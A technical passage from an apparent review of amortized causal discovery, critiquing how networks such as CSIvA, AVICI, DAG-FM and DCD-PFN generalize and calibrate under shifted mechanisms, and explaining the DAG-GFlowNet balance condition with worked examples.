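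Montagna and colleagues rescaled every variable to remove differences in variance. Otherwise, a network could often infer the causal direction from variance alone. For example, if a linear mechanism multiplies the cause by 2, the effect has at least four times the cause's variance. Choosing the more variable one as the effect would therefore work well in simulated data, but in real data the variance depends on the units of measurement.

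For every setting, Montagna and colleagues trained three networks with different starting weights and training samples, each on 15,000 datasets of 1,500 rows, and tested each on 1,500 new datasets of the same size. They scored the networks by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. With one arrow between two variables, the SHD is 0 for a correct graph and 1 for a reversed arrow, so the average SHD is the error rate. Random guessing has an expected SHD of 0.5, and its average over 1,500 datasets would usually fall within about 0.025 of that.

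### Errors inside and outside the training class

When the test data came from the training class, most networks had error rates close to zero. They were about as accurate as two conventional algorithms designed for the same data, DirectLiNGAM for linear mechanisms and NoGAM for nonlinear ones with additive noise.

On unseen mechanism classes, accuracy fell to roughly the level of a coin flip. A network trained on linear mechanisms could not find the causal direction in nonlinear data, and the networks trained on the other two classes also failed outside their own class. When only the noise distribution changed, some networks remained accurate and others did not, and Montagna and colleagues found it hard to predict which would. When they repeated the experiments with nonlinear functions drawn from Gaussian processes, networks again failed on unseen mechanism classes, and transfer to new noise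 was again generally poor, except on post-nonlinear data.

This mismatch is often detectable from a scatter plot, as with the curved treatment equation earlier, or plausibly with a check like the one Schmitt and colleagues propose.

It is less clear whether the error comes from the prior or from the network. An exact Bayesian calculation might also have failed. If its prior allows only linear worlds, it compares the best linear model in each direction, and for curved data the better fit need not be in the causal direction. DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linear non-Gaussian worlds but is not trained on simulated datasets, also became less accurate on data that violated its assumption. So the assumption probably accounts for part of CSIvA's error on nonlinear data. Measuring that part would require exact posteriors for the same datasets, which Montagna and colleagues did not compute.

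When trained only on linear Gaussian data, where the causal direction is not identifiable, CSIvA had an error rate of about 0.5 on every class tested, including those in which the direction is identifiable. No feature of the training datasets helped to predict the label, so training gave the network no signal for learning the asymmetries that reveal the direction in the identifiable classes.

### One distribution with a model in each direction

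An example that Montagna and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Hoyer and colleagues shows how the training class determines the right answer. Let $X$ and $N$ be independent, each with the Gumbel density $p(x) = \exp(-x - e^{-x})$, and let

$$Y = -X + N.$$

The mechanism is linear, with non-Gaussian noise. No linear model with an arrow from $Y$ to $X$ produces the same joint distribution, so the direction is identifiable within the linear non-Gaussian class.

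A nonlinear model in the other direction does produce the same distribution. Let $Y$ have the logistic density $p_Y(y) = e^{-y}/(1+e^{-y})^2$, and let

$$X = \log(1 + e^{-y}) + \tilde N, \qquad p_{\tilde N}(n) = \exp(-2n - e^{-n}),$$

where $y$ is the value of $Y$ and $\tilde N$ is independent of $Y$. To check that the two models agree, multiply the density of the cause by the density of the noise in each one. The first model gives

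$$p_X(x)\,p_N(y + x) = \exp\!\big(-2x - y - e^{-x}(1 + e^{-y})\big).$$

In the second, the noise is $n = x - \log(1+e^{-y})$, so $e^{-n} = e^{-x}(1+e^{-y})$. The noise density therefore contains a factor $(1+e^{-y})^2$, which cancels the denominator of $p_Y(y)$ and leaves the same expression.

The two worlds are observationally equivalent but respond differently to an intervention. Setting $Y$ to −3 leaves the average of $X$ at about 0.58 if $X$ causes $Y$, and moves it to about 2.63 if $Y$ causes $X$.

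Montagna and colleagues trained one network only on the linear model, another only on the nonlinear model, and a third on equal numbers of datasets from both. The first two found the correct direction when tested on the model they had trained on. The third had an error rate of about 0.5, which is the best possible because both directions are equally probable under its training distribution and no feature of the data favours either one.

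The example also implies that a network could do worse than chance, as with the reversed arrow between $A$ and $B$ earlier. Given data from the nonlinear model, the first network should nearly always predict, wrongly and with high confidence, that $X$ causes $Y$.

In a related experiment, Montagna and colleagues trained networks on various mixtures of linear and nonlinear worlds with Gaussian noise. The networks did well on validation data, but none did better than chance on linear Gaussian data.

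Montagna and colleagues conclude that CSIvA follows identifiability theory and that the 2015 expectation is not fulfilled, because the training data must still encode the assumptions. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had already linked identifiability to the training distribution, so the two papers disagree mainly about how much work learning saves. A user of a trained network need not derive an identifiability theorem, but someone still has to choose which worlds to simulate, with the same consequences as choosing a theorem.

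### Training on several classes at once

The obvious remedy is to simulate more classes. The Gumbel example suggests a drawback, since combining two classes that are each identifiable can create ambiguous cases. Montagna and colleagues argue that such cases are very rare.

Suppose a pair of variables has a model of the general form in both directions:

$$Y = f_2\big(f_1(X) + N_Y\big), \qquad X = g_2\big(g_1(Y) + N_X\big).$$

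Undoing the outer functions gives new variables $\tilde Y = f_2^{-1}(Y)$ and $\tilde X = g_2^{-1}(X)$, which satisfy

$$\tilde Y = f_1\big(g_2(\tilde X)\big) + N_Y, \qquad \tilde X = g_1\big(f_2(\tilde Y)\big) + N_X.$$

The outer functions have disappeared, leaving an ordinary additive-noise model in each direction. Hoyer and colleagues had already shown that, for given functions and a given distribution of $N_Y$, and under some smoothness conditions, such a model can hold in both directions only if the logarithm of the density of $\tilde X$ solves a third-order differential equation. The value, slope and second derivative at one point determine a solution. The model in the other direction then fixes the second derivative, which leaves two free numbers. The possible densities of a continuous variable form an infinite-dimensional space, so a family with two free numbers is a negligible part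 of it.

However, these cases can still be common in practice, even though they are negligible among all possible densities. They include linear Gaussian worlds, which a simulator can easily produce often. The argument also assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution exactly. With only 1,500 rows, a world close to an ambiguous one may be just as hard to resolve. Finally, the argument covers only mechanisms of the general form above, which excludes most mechanisms in which the noise grows with the cause.

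The mixed-training experiments suggest that ambiguous pairs are uncommon when the three simulated classes are combined. Montagna and colleagues kept the total at 15,000 training datasets but split them evenly between two or three mechanism classes. On linear and nonlinear test data, the error rate fell from about 0.5 for networks trained on a single other class to about 0.2, and on post-nonlinear data it was lower still. When they instead gave the mixed network 15,000 datasets from each class, it did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone, and sometimes better on post-nonlinear data. If ambiguous pairs were common, the mixed network should have done worse.

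The network trained on all three classes had seen examples of every class in the test, so its improvement shows that one network can cover several classes but isn't evidence that variety helps with a class missing from training. Stith and colleagues cite the result in support of varied training priors and describe it as better generalization to unseen causal structures. In these experiments, the graph always had one arrow between two variables, while the mechanisms and noise varied. For larger graphs, *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports errors on new combinations of familiar components.

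Training on a mix of noise distributions also worked well. With the mechanism class fixed, networks trained on six kinds of noise had error rates below 0.1 on almost all test data. The exception was random neural-network noise, with an error rate of about 0.2 on linear and nonlinear data. Montagna and colleagues point out that a designer can list the main classes of mechanism more easily than all possible noise distributions. Some conventional methods, by contrast, accept any noise distribution but only a narrow class of mechanisms.

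Nobody knows the mechanism class of most real datasets, so real data are the study's closest test outside the prior. Montagna and colleagues trained a network on all three mechanism classes and six noise distributions, then tested it on 102 Tübingen pairs and 14 pairs from three other sources. It matched or beat both the networks trained on one class and four conventional methods. They advise caution about these results. Only the Tübingen comparison has a sizeable sample, since two of the other sources supplied just three pairs and two pairs.

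### Error rates do not show confidence

A network with an error rate of 0.5 can have any level of confidence. Suppose two networks each find the right direction in 750 of 1,500 datasets. One gives both directions a probability of 50% every time, while the other gives its chosen direction 99%. They have the same SHD, but an analyst who relied on the second network would be misled half the time.

Several of the results near 0.5 come from cases where an exact calculation under the training prior would give very different levels of uncertainty.

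| Training data | Test data | Error rate | Exact posterior under the training prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel example, both directions | Same | About 0.5 | 50% for each direction |
| Linear Gaussian | Other classes | About 0.5 | 50% for each direction |
| One identifiable mechanism class | Another mechanism class | About 0.5 | Often close to 0% or 100% |

In the first row, the uncertainty is correct and nothing in the data could reduce it. In the second, a linear Gaussian model uses only the correlation between the rescaled variables, which is the same in both directions. It ignores the features of the data that identify the direction, so its answer is more uncertain than it needs to be.

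The third row of the table is the dangerous case. Evidence accumulates over data rows even when every candidate model is wrong. With 1,500 rows, an average log-likelihood difference of about 0.003 per row between the best models in the two directions is enough to give one of them a probability of 99%. An exact posterior would therefore often put nearly all its probability on one direction, and on unfamiliar mechanisms that could easily be the wrong one. A network trained on the same prior may or may not do the same, since it was never trained on such data. Montagna and colleagues report only the errors in CSIvA's graphs, although CSIvA also computes the probabilities that would show whether it does.

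Lopez-Paz and colleagues ranked the Tübingen pairs by their classifier's predicted probability and plotted its accuracy as they required it to classify more of them. The plot shows whether the more confident answers are more often right, but it does not test calibration. A classifier whose probabilities were always between 95% and 99% could rank the pairs sensibly and still be right only 80% of the time.

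In the linear Gaussian test, which used the same class of worlds as training, Dhir and colleagues sampled graphs from CSIvA and found an almost even split between the two directions. But the reported shares pool samples from 100 datasets, half with each direction, so a network that chose a direction at random for each dataset, with complete confidence, would produce nearly the same shares. It is more likely that the network was uncertain, because the logarithmic penalty discourages such behaviour on training data, but the pooled figures are not enough to confirm this. For 20-variable graphs, Dhir and colleagues also report log probabilities, which do penalize misplaced confidence.

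In their discussion, they also distinguish error due to the prior from error due to the network. They do not bound the combined error, and say that stronger claims would need a more rigorous treatment.

*SVI-DAG* (2026) measures a method's confidence under a wrong prior in a two-variable problem. The method approximates the posterior separately for each dataset, so it has no training simulator. The test used 1,000 rows in which the first variable caused the second, and a prior that gave the true arrow a probability of 1% and the reverse arrow 99%. On linear Gaussian data, 84.7% of the sampled graphs reversed the true arrow. With the correct prior, 83.2% had the arrow right, and a neutral prior gave a balanced result. Linear Gaussian data cannot distinguish the two directions, so these differences come from the prior.

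On nonlinear data, where the direction is identifiable, 95.2% of the samples had the true arrow under the correct prior, but 86.4% had no arrow under the wrong prior, even though the variables were dependent. With 1,000 rows, exact inference would normally detect a clear dependence even with a prior of 1%, so the method's approximation may have contributed to this error. The experiment confirms that a wrong prior can produce a confident wrong answer even when the direction is identifiable from the data. However, the prior was wrong about arrows rather than mechanisms, and the experiment did not use an amortized network.

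None of these experiments measures how confident an amortized network is about causal direction when the mechanism class is absent from its training data. Balazadeh and colleagues examined interval coverage on unfamiliar families of functions, but for treatment effects. A corresponding test of CSIvA could reuse the existing networks and test datasets, and would only need to record the probability of each direction alongside the predicted graph.

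## Predicting larger causal graphs under shifted mechanisms, noise and graph types

With three or more variables, a dataset can reveal some causal directions without any assumption about the form of the mechanisms. Suppose $A$ and $B$ both cause $C$ and have no other connection. Then $A$ and $B$ are independent overall but usually dependent among rows with similar values of $C$. Under standard assumptions, including no hidden confounders, only one arrangement of arrows produces this pattern, whether the mechanisms are linear or nonlinear. Two variables alone cannot show such a pattern, so in the two-variable tests CSIvA could use only the shapes of the mechanism and the noise. A network for larger graphs could therefore transfer better to unseen mechanisms, and several studies claim that theirs does.

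Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022) introduced AVICI, the usual reference point, in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* and called its networks highly robust to distributional shift.

### How AVICI predicts a graph

AVICI maps a dataset $D$ to a distribution $q$ over graphs $G$. Training uses the usual logarithmic penalty, which amounts to minimizing the average $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p(G \mid D)$ is the exact posterior. Most variational methods instead minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which tends to produce distributions that are too narrow and requires a formula for the probability of the data given the graph. AVICI needs only simulated pairs of graphs and datasets, so it can use simulators that have no such formula.

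The network keeps a vector for every cell of the data table. Its eight layers alternate between variables and rows, as CSIvA's do. It then takes the maximum over the rows, which leaves one vector per variable, and converts that into a vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the variable as a cause and a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ for it as an effect. The probability of an arrow from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\theta_{ij} = \sigma\big(\tau\, \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j + b\big),$$

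where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ and $b$ are learned. Shuffling the rows does not change the answer, and reordering the variables reorders the arrows in the same way. The network doesn't have to learn these symmetries from examples, and it accepts tables of any size. Lorch and colleagues trained it on 2 to 50 variables with 200 rows, and ran most tests on 30 variables with 1,000 rows.

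### What independent edge probabilities lose

AVICI treats the arrows as independent, so the probability of a graph is a product with one factor for each possible arrow. Suppose the data show that $A$ and $B$ are directly connected but leave both directions equally likely. The best independent approximation gives each arrow its exact posterior probability, 0.5. The product then assigns probability 0.25 to each of four graphs: $A \to B$ alone, $B \to A$ alone, both arrows, and neither.

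| Graph | Exact posterior | Independent edges |
|---|---|---|
| $A \to B$ only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $B \to A$ only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Arrows both ways | 0 | 0.25 |
| No arrow | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability goes to graphs that the exact posterior rules out. The average penalty is $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39, compared with 0.69 for the exact posterior. More training cannot close this gap, because no setting of the two probabilities does better. The errors multiply across pairs, so if a graph has ten such pairs, only about one in a thousand graphs sampled from the independent probabilities has exactly one arrow in every pair.

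Treating arrows as independent can give wrong probabilities for combinations of arrows, even when the probability of each arrow is right. For example, data on three variables may be compatible only with $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$, each with posterior probability 1/3. The arrow $A \to B$ then has probability 1/3 and $B \to C$ has probability 2/3. Treating them as independent gives the path $A \to B \to C$ a probability of 2/9 instead of 1/3. It also gives $A \to B \leftarrow C$ a probability of 1/9, although its posterior probability is zero.

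AVICI trains its linear and nonlinear networks with a penalty against loops. The penalty is the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) of the matrix of edge probabilities, and training pushes its average towards zero. With two variables it equals $\sqrt{\theta_{AB}\,\theta_{BA}}$, which is zero only if at least one direction has probability zero. When the direction is unidentifiable, this constraint conflicts with the exact posterior and favours certainty that the data do not support. Training enforces the constraint only approximately, so the size of the effect is unclear.

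Networks that model whole graphs, such as CSIvA, avoid the problem. BCNP, the neural-process model of Dhir and colleagues, combines an ordering $\tau$ of the variables with arrows that follow the ordering:

$$p(G \mid D) = \sum_{\tau} p(G \mid \tau, D)\,p(\tau \mid D).$$

For the ambiguous pair, giving each ordering probability 0.5 and the arrow along it probability 1 reproduces the exact posterior. This is why BCNP's samples split almost evenly between the two directions in the earlier two-variable check, while half of AVICI's samples had either no arrow or arrows in both directions. But a better form of output does not teach a model about unfamiliar mechanisms. CSIvA's output has this form too, and its performance still fell to roughly chance on unseen classes.

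### AVICI on shifted data

Lorch and colleagues trained three networks, each on a different kind of simulated world. The first kind had linear mechanisms, and the second had smooth nonlinear mechanisms drawn from Gaussian processes. Both had additive Gaussian noise in training. The third kind came from SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. In SERGIO, genes raise or lower each other's production rates in a noisy dynamical system, and each simulated cell is a snapshot of the system's steady state. SERGIO then adds measurement errors typical of sequencing machines, such as recording many active genes as zero.

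The shifted test data changed three things together:

- For the linear and nonlinear worlds, the training graphs were of two random types, Erdős–Rényi (each arrow drawn independently) and scale-free (a few variables have many arrows). Most test graphs came from three other types, including graphs with communities. The gene tests used pieces of the known regulatory networks of *E. coli* and yeast.
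- The mechanisms stayed in the same family but had different parameters. Linear slopes had sizes from 1 to 3 in training and from 0.5 to 2 or from 2 to 4 in the test.
- The noise became Laplace or Cauchy, with a spread that depended on the causes. The gene tests used measurement errors from other sequencing machines.

More than half of the shifted slopes are still in the training range. The noise change is larger because the spread of the noise now depends on the causes, which puts the mechanisms outside the additive-noise class used in training.

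In a separate test, Lorch and colleagues gave the shifted nonlinear data to the linear network and the shifted linear data to the nonlinear one. The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted arrows that exist) and recall (the share of existing arrows that the network predicts). An arrow counts as predicted if the network gives it a probability above 50%. In the rows marked "with interventions", half of the dataset came from experiments on single variables.

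| Test data | Same distribution as training | Shifted | Shifted, network trained on the other function class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.828 | 0.672 | 0.191 |
| Linear, with interventions | 0.948 | 0.819 | 0.452 |
| Nonlinear | 0.838 | 0.618 | 0.273 |
| Nonlinear, with interventions | 0.927 | 0.707 | 0.420 |
| Gene activity | 0.064 | 0.000 | |
| Gene activity, with interventions | 0.316 | 0.338 | |

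On the shifted linear and nonlinear data, AVICI still had a higher F1 than every conventional method in the comparison. Part of its drop may be because the shifted data are harder, since GIES, a conventional method that assumes linear Gaussian mechanisms, also fell from 0.942 to 0.736 on linear data with interventions. On nonlinear data without interventions, however, the best conventional method, GraN-DAG, stayed at about 0.48 while AVICI lost 0.22, so the likelier cause there is that the data were unfamiliar to AVICI.

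The gene network did slightly better on shifted data with interventions. Lorch and colleagues explain that AVICI predicts arrows around highly connected genes more accurately, and that the real regulatory networks contain more such genes than the random training graphs.

### Calibration of the edge probabilities

Lorch and colleagues also measured whether AVICI's edge probabilities match the frequency of real arrows. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by probability and computed the expected calibration error (ECE),

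$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{share of arrows that exist in bin } m - \text{average probability in bin } m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$. Without interventions, the ECE was 0.013 on linear data, 0.024 on nonlinear data and 0.018 on gene data. With interventions it was 0.011, 0.022 and 0.024. The other methods ranged from 0.027 to 0.199.

All these figures come from the fully shifted data, with new graph types, parameters and noise, so they are evidence of calibration outside the training distribution. However, each network was tested on the function class it had trained on, and the figures cannot show how much the shift worsened the results.

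A low ECE is easy to reach on sparse graphs, though. Thirty variables have 870 possible arrows, and most don't exist. Suppose a network gives 50 arrows a probability of 90%, only half of those exist, and its other predictions are perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is $\frac{50}{870} \times 0.4 = 0.023$, about the same as AVICI's on nonlinear data, even though those 50 predictions are badly overconfident. A plot of observed frequency against predicted probability would show this. Lorch and colleagues report that AVICI's plots stay close to the diagonal across the whole range, which is better evidence of calibration than its ECE.

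The gene data without interventions are an extreme case, with an F1 of 0.000 and an ECE of 0.018. A network gets this combination when it gives every possible arrow a low probability near the overall frequency of arrows. Its probabilities are well calibrated, but at the 50% threshold they reveal almost nothing about any particular gene. The ECE also evaluates each arrow separately, so it doesn't detect the two-way loops and other errors that come from predicting arrows independently.

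For networks tested on the other function class, Lorch and colleagues report accuracy and ranking measures but no calibration. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) allows a rough check. If a network is calibrated, more than half of the arrows it gives a probability above 50% are in the true graph. Including them removes more errors than it adds, so the predicted graph has, on average, no more errors than an empty graph. An empty graph's SHD is the number of true arrows, which averages roughly 50 or fewer under the simulator's settings.

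On linear data without interventions, the nonlinear network had an average SHD of 93.4 (standard error 20.1), compared with 18.9 for the linear network. So the nonlinear network must have assigned probabilities above 50% to many non-existent arrows, which makes it overconfident on this unseen function class, although the large standard error leaves some doubt. The linear network had an SHD of 36.4 on nonlinear data, which isn't enough to tell whether it was overconfident there.

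The prior alone may not explain this overconfidence. Linear mechanisms are improbable under the Gaussian-process prior but not impossible, so exact inference might have been less overconfident. Nobody has computed the exact posteriors needed to separate error due to the prior from error due to the amortized approximation.

### Newer networks and how far their tests go

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-FM*, use the prior to try to make the causal direction identifiable. Their network trains on four families of mechanism: the three identifiable classes from the two-variable tests and a heteroscedastic one, in which the spread of the noise depends on the causes. One graph can mix several families. They prove that, under some further conditions, the exact posterior gives the true graph a probability of 1 when the observed distribution is known. The training data also include a general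 mechanism, in which the function takes the noise as another input, and the proof does not cover it.

DAG-FM finds a leaf, a variable with no effects among those remaining, then selects the leaf's causes, removes the leaf and repeats, so the resulting graph is always acyclic. A router estimates which family produced each variable and passes the task to a part of the network specialized in that family. Each step takes the most probable leaf, however small the margin, so in the 50–50 case DAG-FM returns one of the two arrows, and the final graph doesn't show that the other was equally probable.

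DAG-FM had an F1 of 0.67 on 20-variable graphs drawn from its own prior. Four other amortized networks, including a public version of AVICI, scored between 0.37 and 0.57, but they had trained on different priors. Chen and colleagues then tested four departures from DAG-FM's prior, and at least two were smaller than they look.

The unseen graph type had communities, as in one of AVICI's tests. The unseen noise was half-normal or Weibull, with both Weibull parameters fixed at 1. A Weibull distribution with those settings is the exponential distribution, which was already in the training set.

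The unseen mechanism had the form

$$Y = h\big(a(X) + b(X)\,U\big),$$

where $U$ is noise and $h$ is invertible. Training had included $a(X) + b(X)U$ and $h(a(X)+U)$ separately, so the test combines familiar parts. In fact, training probably included the combination too. After simulating a dataset, the program passed up to half of its variables through the same kinds of invertible function. If such a variable came from $a(X)+b(X)U$ and had no effects of its own, its recorded values had exactly the "unseen" form. The remaining test mixed this mechanism with the familiar ones.

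Chen and colleagues report that DAG-FM outperformed the other networks in all four tests. They measured only accuracy, and the ranking does not show how much accuracy DAG-FM lost under the shift.

*DCD-PFN* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a larger jump. Its network predicts each variable's Markov boundary, the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of the rest. A conventional procedure then removes variables from these sets, checks which others drop out, and works out the connections and some of their directions. It leaves an edge undirected when conditional independences cannot settle the direction, so the output is a class of equivalent graphs instead of a single graph.

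The training data came from Erdős–Rényi graphs with functions such as random neural networks and decision trees. The test data came from scale-free graphs with explicit functions, such as cubes and exponentials, and much stronger noise. In the test data, a variable's causes explained at most half of its variance and sometimes only 4%. With this much noise, even an exact posterior should be quite uncertain.

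| Variables | DCD-PFN precision | DCD-PFN recall | DCD-PFN F1 | AVICI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.289 | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| 15 | 0.883 | 0.260 | 0.391 | 0.281 |
| 20 | 0.826 | 0.301 | 0.435 | 0.231 |

DCD-PFN found fewer than a third of the connections, but most of those it reported were right. Guan and colleagues describe its F1 as nearly 90% higher than AVICI's in every setting, although their figures show increases of 63%, 39% and 88%. With 20 variables, AVICI's average SHD was 21.8, slightly worse than the 19 an empty graph would score, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

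The high precision suggests cautious predictions, but Guan and colleagues do not test the probabilities behind them. The mechanisms, noise and graph types all changed at once, and the comparison has no score on data from the training prior, so the effect of changing the mechanisms alone is unknown.

They also tested the network on the Sachs dataset, which contains real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The network found 30% of the accepted connections with no false ones, while AVICI had an F1 of 0.148. Lorch and colleagues caution that some experts dispute the accepted graph, and that the data may contain hidden confounders and feedback.

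### Networks that learn only part of the task

The remaining two methods use a pre-trained network for one step and leave the graph to something else. Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks*, use TabPFN to predict each variable from its proposed causes. They split the data into a part $D_1$ for context and a part $D_2$ for evaluation, and score a graph $G$ by

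$$s(G) = \sum_i \log p\big(D_2^{(i)} \mid D_1, \mathrm{pa}_G(i)\big) - \lambda\,|G|,$$

where $D_2^{(i)}$ holds the evaluation values of variable $i$, $\mathrm{pa}_G(i)$ are its direct causes in $G$, and $\lambda$ penalizes each of the $|G|$ arrows. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then searches for graphs with a high score.

TabPFN made the score far more reliable on synthetic data. With five variables and 250 rows, an average of 55 wrong graphs outscored the true one when ordinary neural networks made the predictions, and none did when TabPFN made them. The results for whole graphs were much less uniform. The table gives the SHD between equivalence classes, so edge directions that the data cannot determine do not count as errors.

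| Data | TabPFN-based method | DCDI (neural network) | PC (independence tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 variables | 1.4 | 17.3 | 18.4 |
| Synthetic, 30 variables | 17.5 | 38.9 | 59.8 |
| SERGIO, 10 genes | 31.6 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| Causal Chambers, 20 variables | 44 | 49 | 38 |

Causal Chambers is a physical apparatus with a known causal graph. Sypniewski and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's prior fits their synthetic worlds but not Causal Chambers or SERGIO. This is plausible, but they did not test it. DCDI and PC do not use TabPFN's prior, and they did about as badly on SERGIO, so the gene data may be difficult for all three methods. Training TabPFN on a prior closer to the SERGIO worlds and repeating the experiment would separate the two explanations.

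The method returns a distribution over acyclic graphs, which Sypniewski and colleagues call a posterior. But the search maximizes the average score, whereas GFlowNets are trained to sample graphs in proportion to a reward. The average score is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring graph, so if two equivalent graphs have nearly equal scores, a tiny estimation error can decide which one gets all the probability. The spread that remains when the search stops therefore does not measure posterior uncertainty. The evaluation covers only SHD, so it does not test that spread either.

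In *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations*, Mahajan, Gladrow and colleagues (2024) train a network, Cond-FiP, that predicts the mechanisms from a dataset and its causal graph, rather than predicting the graph. It can therefore also generate data under interventions. They report that it performs about as well as methods trained separately on each dataset, inside and outside the training distribution, and better when data are scarce.

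This form of transfer is easier because, when the graph is known and the noise is additive with mean zero, each mechanism is the average of a variable given its causes. Ordinary regression can estimate that average without having to infer causal directions. Cond-FiP also assumes additive noise, so it cannot represent mechanisms with other kinds of noise.

The network is trained to minimize the squared error between the predicted and the true mechanism. The optimal prediction under that loss is the posterior average, a single estimate that doesn't show how uncertain the posterior is. In the earlier example of $A$ and $B$ with a correlation of 0.8, the predicted effect of setting $A$ therefore depends entirely on which graph the network receives. Mahajan and colleagues suggest using a network such as AVICI to infer the graph when it is unknown, but passing on a single graph would discard any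 uncertainty in AVICI's output about the direction of the edge.

### Why larger graphs seem to transfer better

Most of the favourable results come from tests on data similar to the training data. AVICI's main tests used the same function class as its training, and DAG-FM was trained on the components of the mechanism described as unseen, and probably on the mechanism itself. DAG-FM was also trained on many families, which resembles the mixed training that helped CSIvA.

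AVICI's training and test worlds may also share an artefact. In a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ where every slope is 2 and every noise term has variance 1, the variables have variances 1, 5 and 21, so $X_1$ explains 80% of the variance of $X_2$, and $X_2$ explains 95% of the variance of $X_3$. Lorch and colleagues rescaled the variables after simulating the whole dataset, which removes the differences in variance but keeps these percentages. A network could learn that more predictable variables tend to come later, and this rule would still work on many of the shifted linear worlds.

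Chen and colleagues rescale each variable as they generate it to prevent such shortcuts. On their linear non-Gaussian benchmark, the public version of AVICI had an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.672 for a different version on the shifted linear data of Lorch and colleagues. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, as do the two versions of AVICI, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The exchange of linear and nonlinear networks is the closest counterpart to the two-variable experiments, and its results are much less favourable. Without interventions, F1 fell to 0.191 and 0.273. Random guessing would score about 0.06 on graphs this sparse, so something transferred, but not necessarily knowledge of direction. A network that found every connected pair and chose each direction at random would get half of its arrows right, giving an F1 of about 0.5. All four scores in that test, including those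 with interventions, are below 0.5, so they are compatible with near-chance transfer of direction, as in the two-variable case, combined with some ability to find connected pairs.

F1 and SHD both combine errors about whether variables are connected with errors about direction, so they cannot confirm this reading. Reporting the share of correct directions among correctly connected pairs would test it. The gain from interventions also supports this reading. An experiment on a variable changes its effects but not its causes, whatever the mechanism, and adding such data raised the two scores to 0.452 and 0.420.

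## GFlowNet samplers over causal graphs and the assumptions in their reward

A network trained on simulated datasets has to extrapolate when a real dataset is unlike any of them. A GFlowNet sampler avoids this problem by training on the real dataset. This requires a formula for the probability of the data under each graph, but no simulator. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version, DAG-GFlowNet, which samples whole causal graphs from an approximate posterior.

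### Building a graph one arrow at a time

DAG-GFlowNet produces each sample in four steps.

1. The program starts with a graph that has no arrows.
2. A mask blocks every arrow that is already in the graph or would close a loop. If the graph contains $A \to B \to C$, for example, the mask blocks $C \to A$.
3. A neural network takes the current graph as input and returns a probability of stopping and a probability for each permitted arrow.
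4. The program draws one of these options at random. If it draws an arrow, it adds the arrow and goes back to step 2. If it draws "stop", the current graph is the sample.

The program keeps a table of which variables can reach which others along the arrows and updates it each time it adds an arrow. It uses the table to rule out arrows that would create a loop, so every sample is acyclic and the program never has to search the whole graph. It also builds each sample from scratch, whereas MCMC moves from one graph to a similar one and can take a long time to reach a distant part of the posterior.

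Training aims to make the probability of each graph $G$ proportional to a reward, which is the graph's prior probability times its marginal likelihood:

$$R(G) = P(G)\,P(D \mid G), \qquad P(D \mid G) = \int P(D \mid G, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid G)\,d\theta.$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\theta$ contains the mechanism parameters, such as slopes. By Bayes' rule, the exact posterior is $R(G)$ divided by the sum of rewards over all graphs. That sum is infeasible to compute for more than a few variables, but the training rule uses only ratios of rewards, so the sum cancels.

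### The balance condition

Let $s(G)$ be the probability of stopping at $G$, and let $F(G' \mid G)$ be the probability of adding the arrow that turns $G$ into $G'$. The method also uses a fixed backward rule, $B(G \mid G')$, which removes one of the arrows of $G'$ at random. If $G'$ has $k$ arrows, $B(G \mid G') = 1/k$. The balance condition is

$$R(G')\,B(G \mid G')\,s(G) = R(G)\,F(G' \mid G)\,s(G')$$

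for every permitted addition.

With two variables there are three possible graphs. Suppose the empty graph has a reward of 1 and the graphs $A \to B$ and $B \to A$ each have a reward of 2. Once either arrow is present, no other arrow is allowed, so the sampler must stop and $s(G') = 1$. The backward probability is also 1, because there is only one arrow to remove. The condition becomes $2s = F$ for each arrow, where $s$ is the probability of stopping at the empty graph and $F$ is the probability of adding that arrow. The probabilities of stopping and of adding each arrow must add up to 1, so $s + 2s + 2s = 1$ and $s = 0.2$. The sampler returns the empty graph with probability 0.2 and each one-arrow graph with probability 0.4, in proportion to their rewards.

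The same result holds for any number of variables. Dividing the condition through gives

$$\frac{F(G' \mid G)}{B(G \mid G')} = \frac{R(G')\,s(G)}{R(G)\,s(G')}.$$

If we multiply these ratios along a route from the empty graph $G_0$ to some graph $G$, everything in between cancels. The probability of following that route and stopping at $G$ is then

$$B(\text{route}) \times R(G) \times \frac{s(G_0)}{R(G_0)}.$$

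The backward probabilities of all routes to $G$ add up to 1, so the total probability of $G$ is proportional to its reward. Without the backward probabilities, graphs with many arrows would be sampled too often, since a graph with ten arrows can be built in $10!$ (about 3.6 million) orders.

The network can satisfy the condition only approximately. Training minimizes the squared logarithm of the ratio of the condition's two sides, averaged over many additions. For the usual choices of prior, adding an arrow changes only the part of the reward for the variable it points to, so the ratio of rewards takes little computation. The program begins by adding arrows at random and gradually relies more on the network, but it always makes some choices at random to keep exploring.

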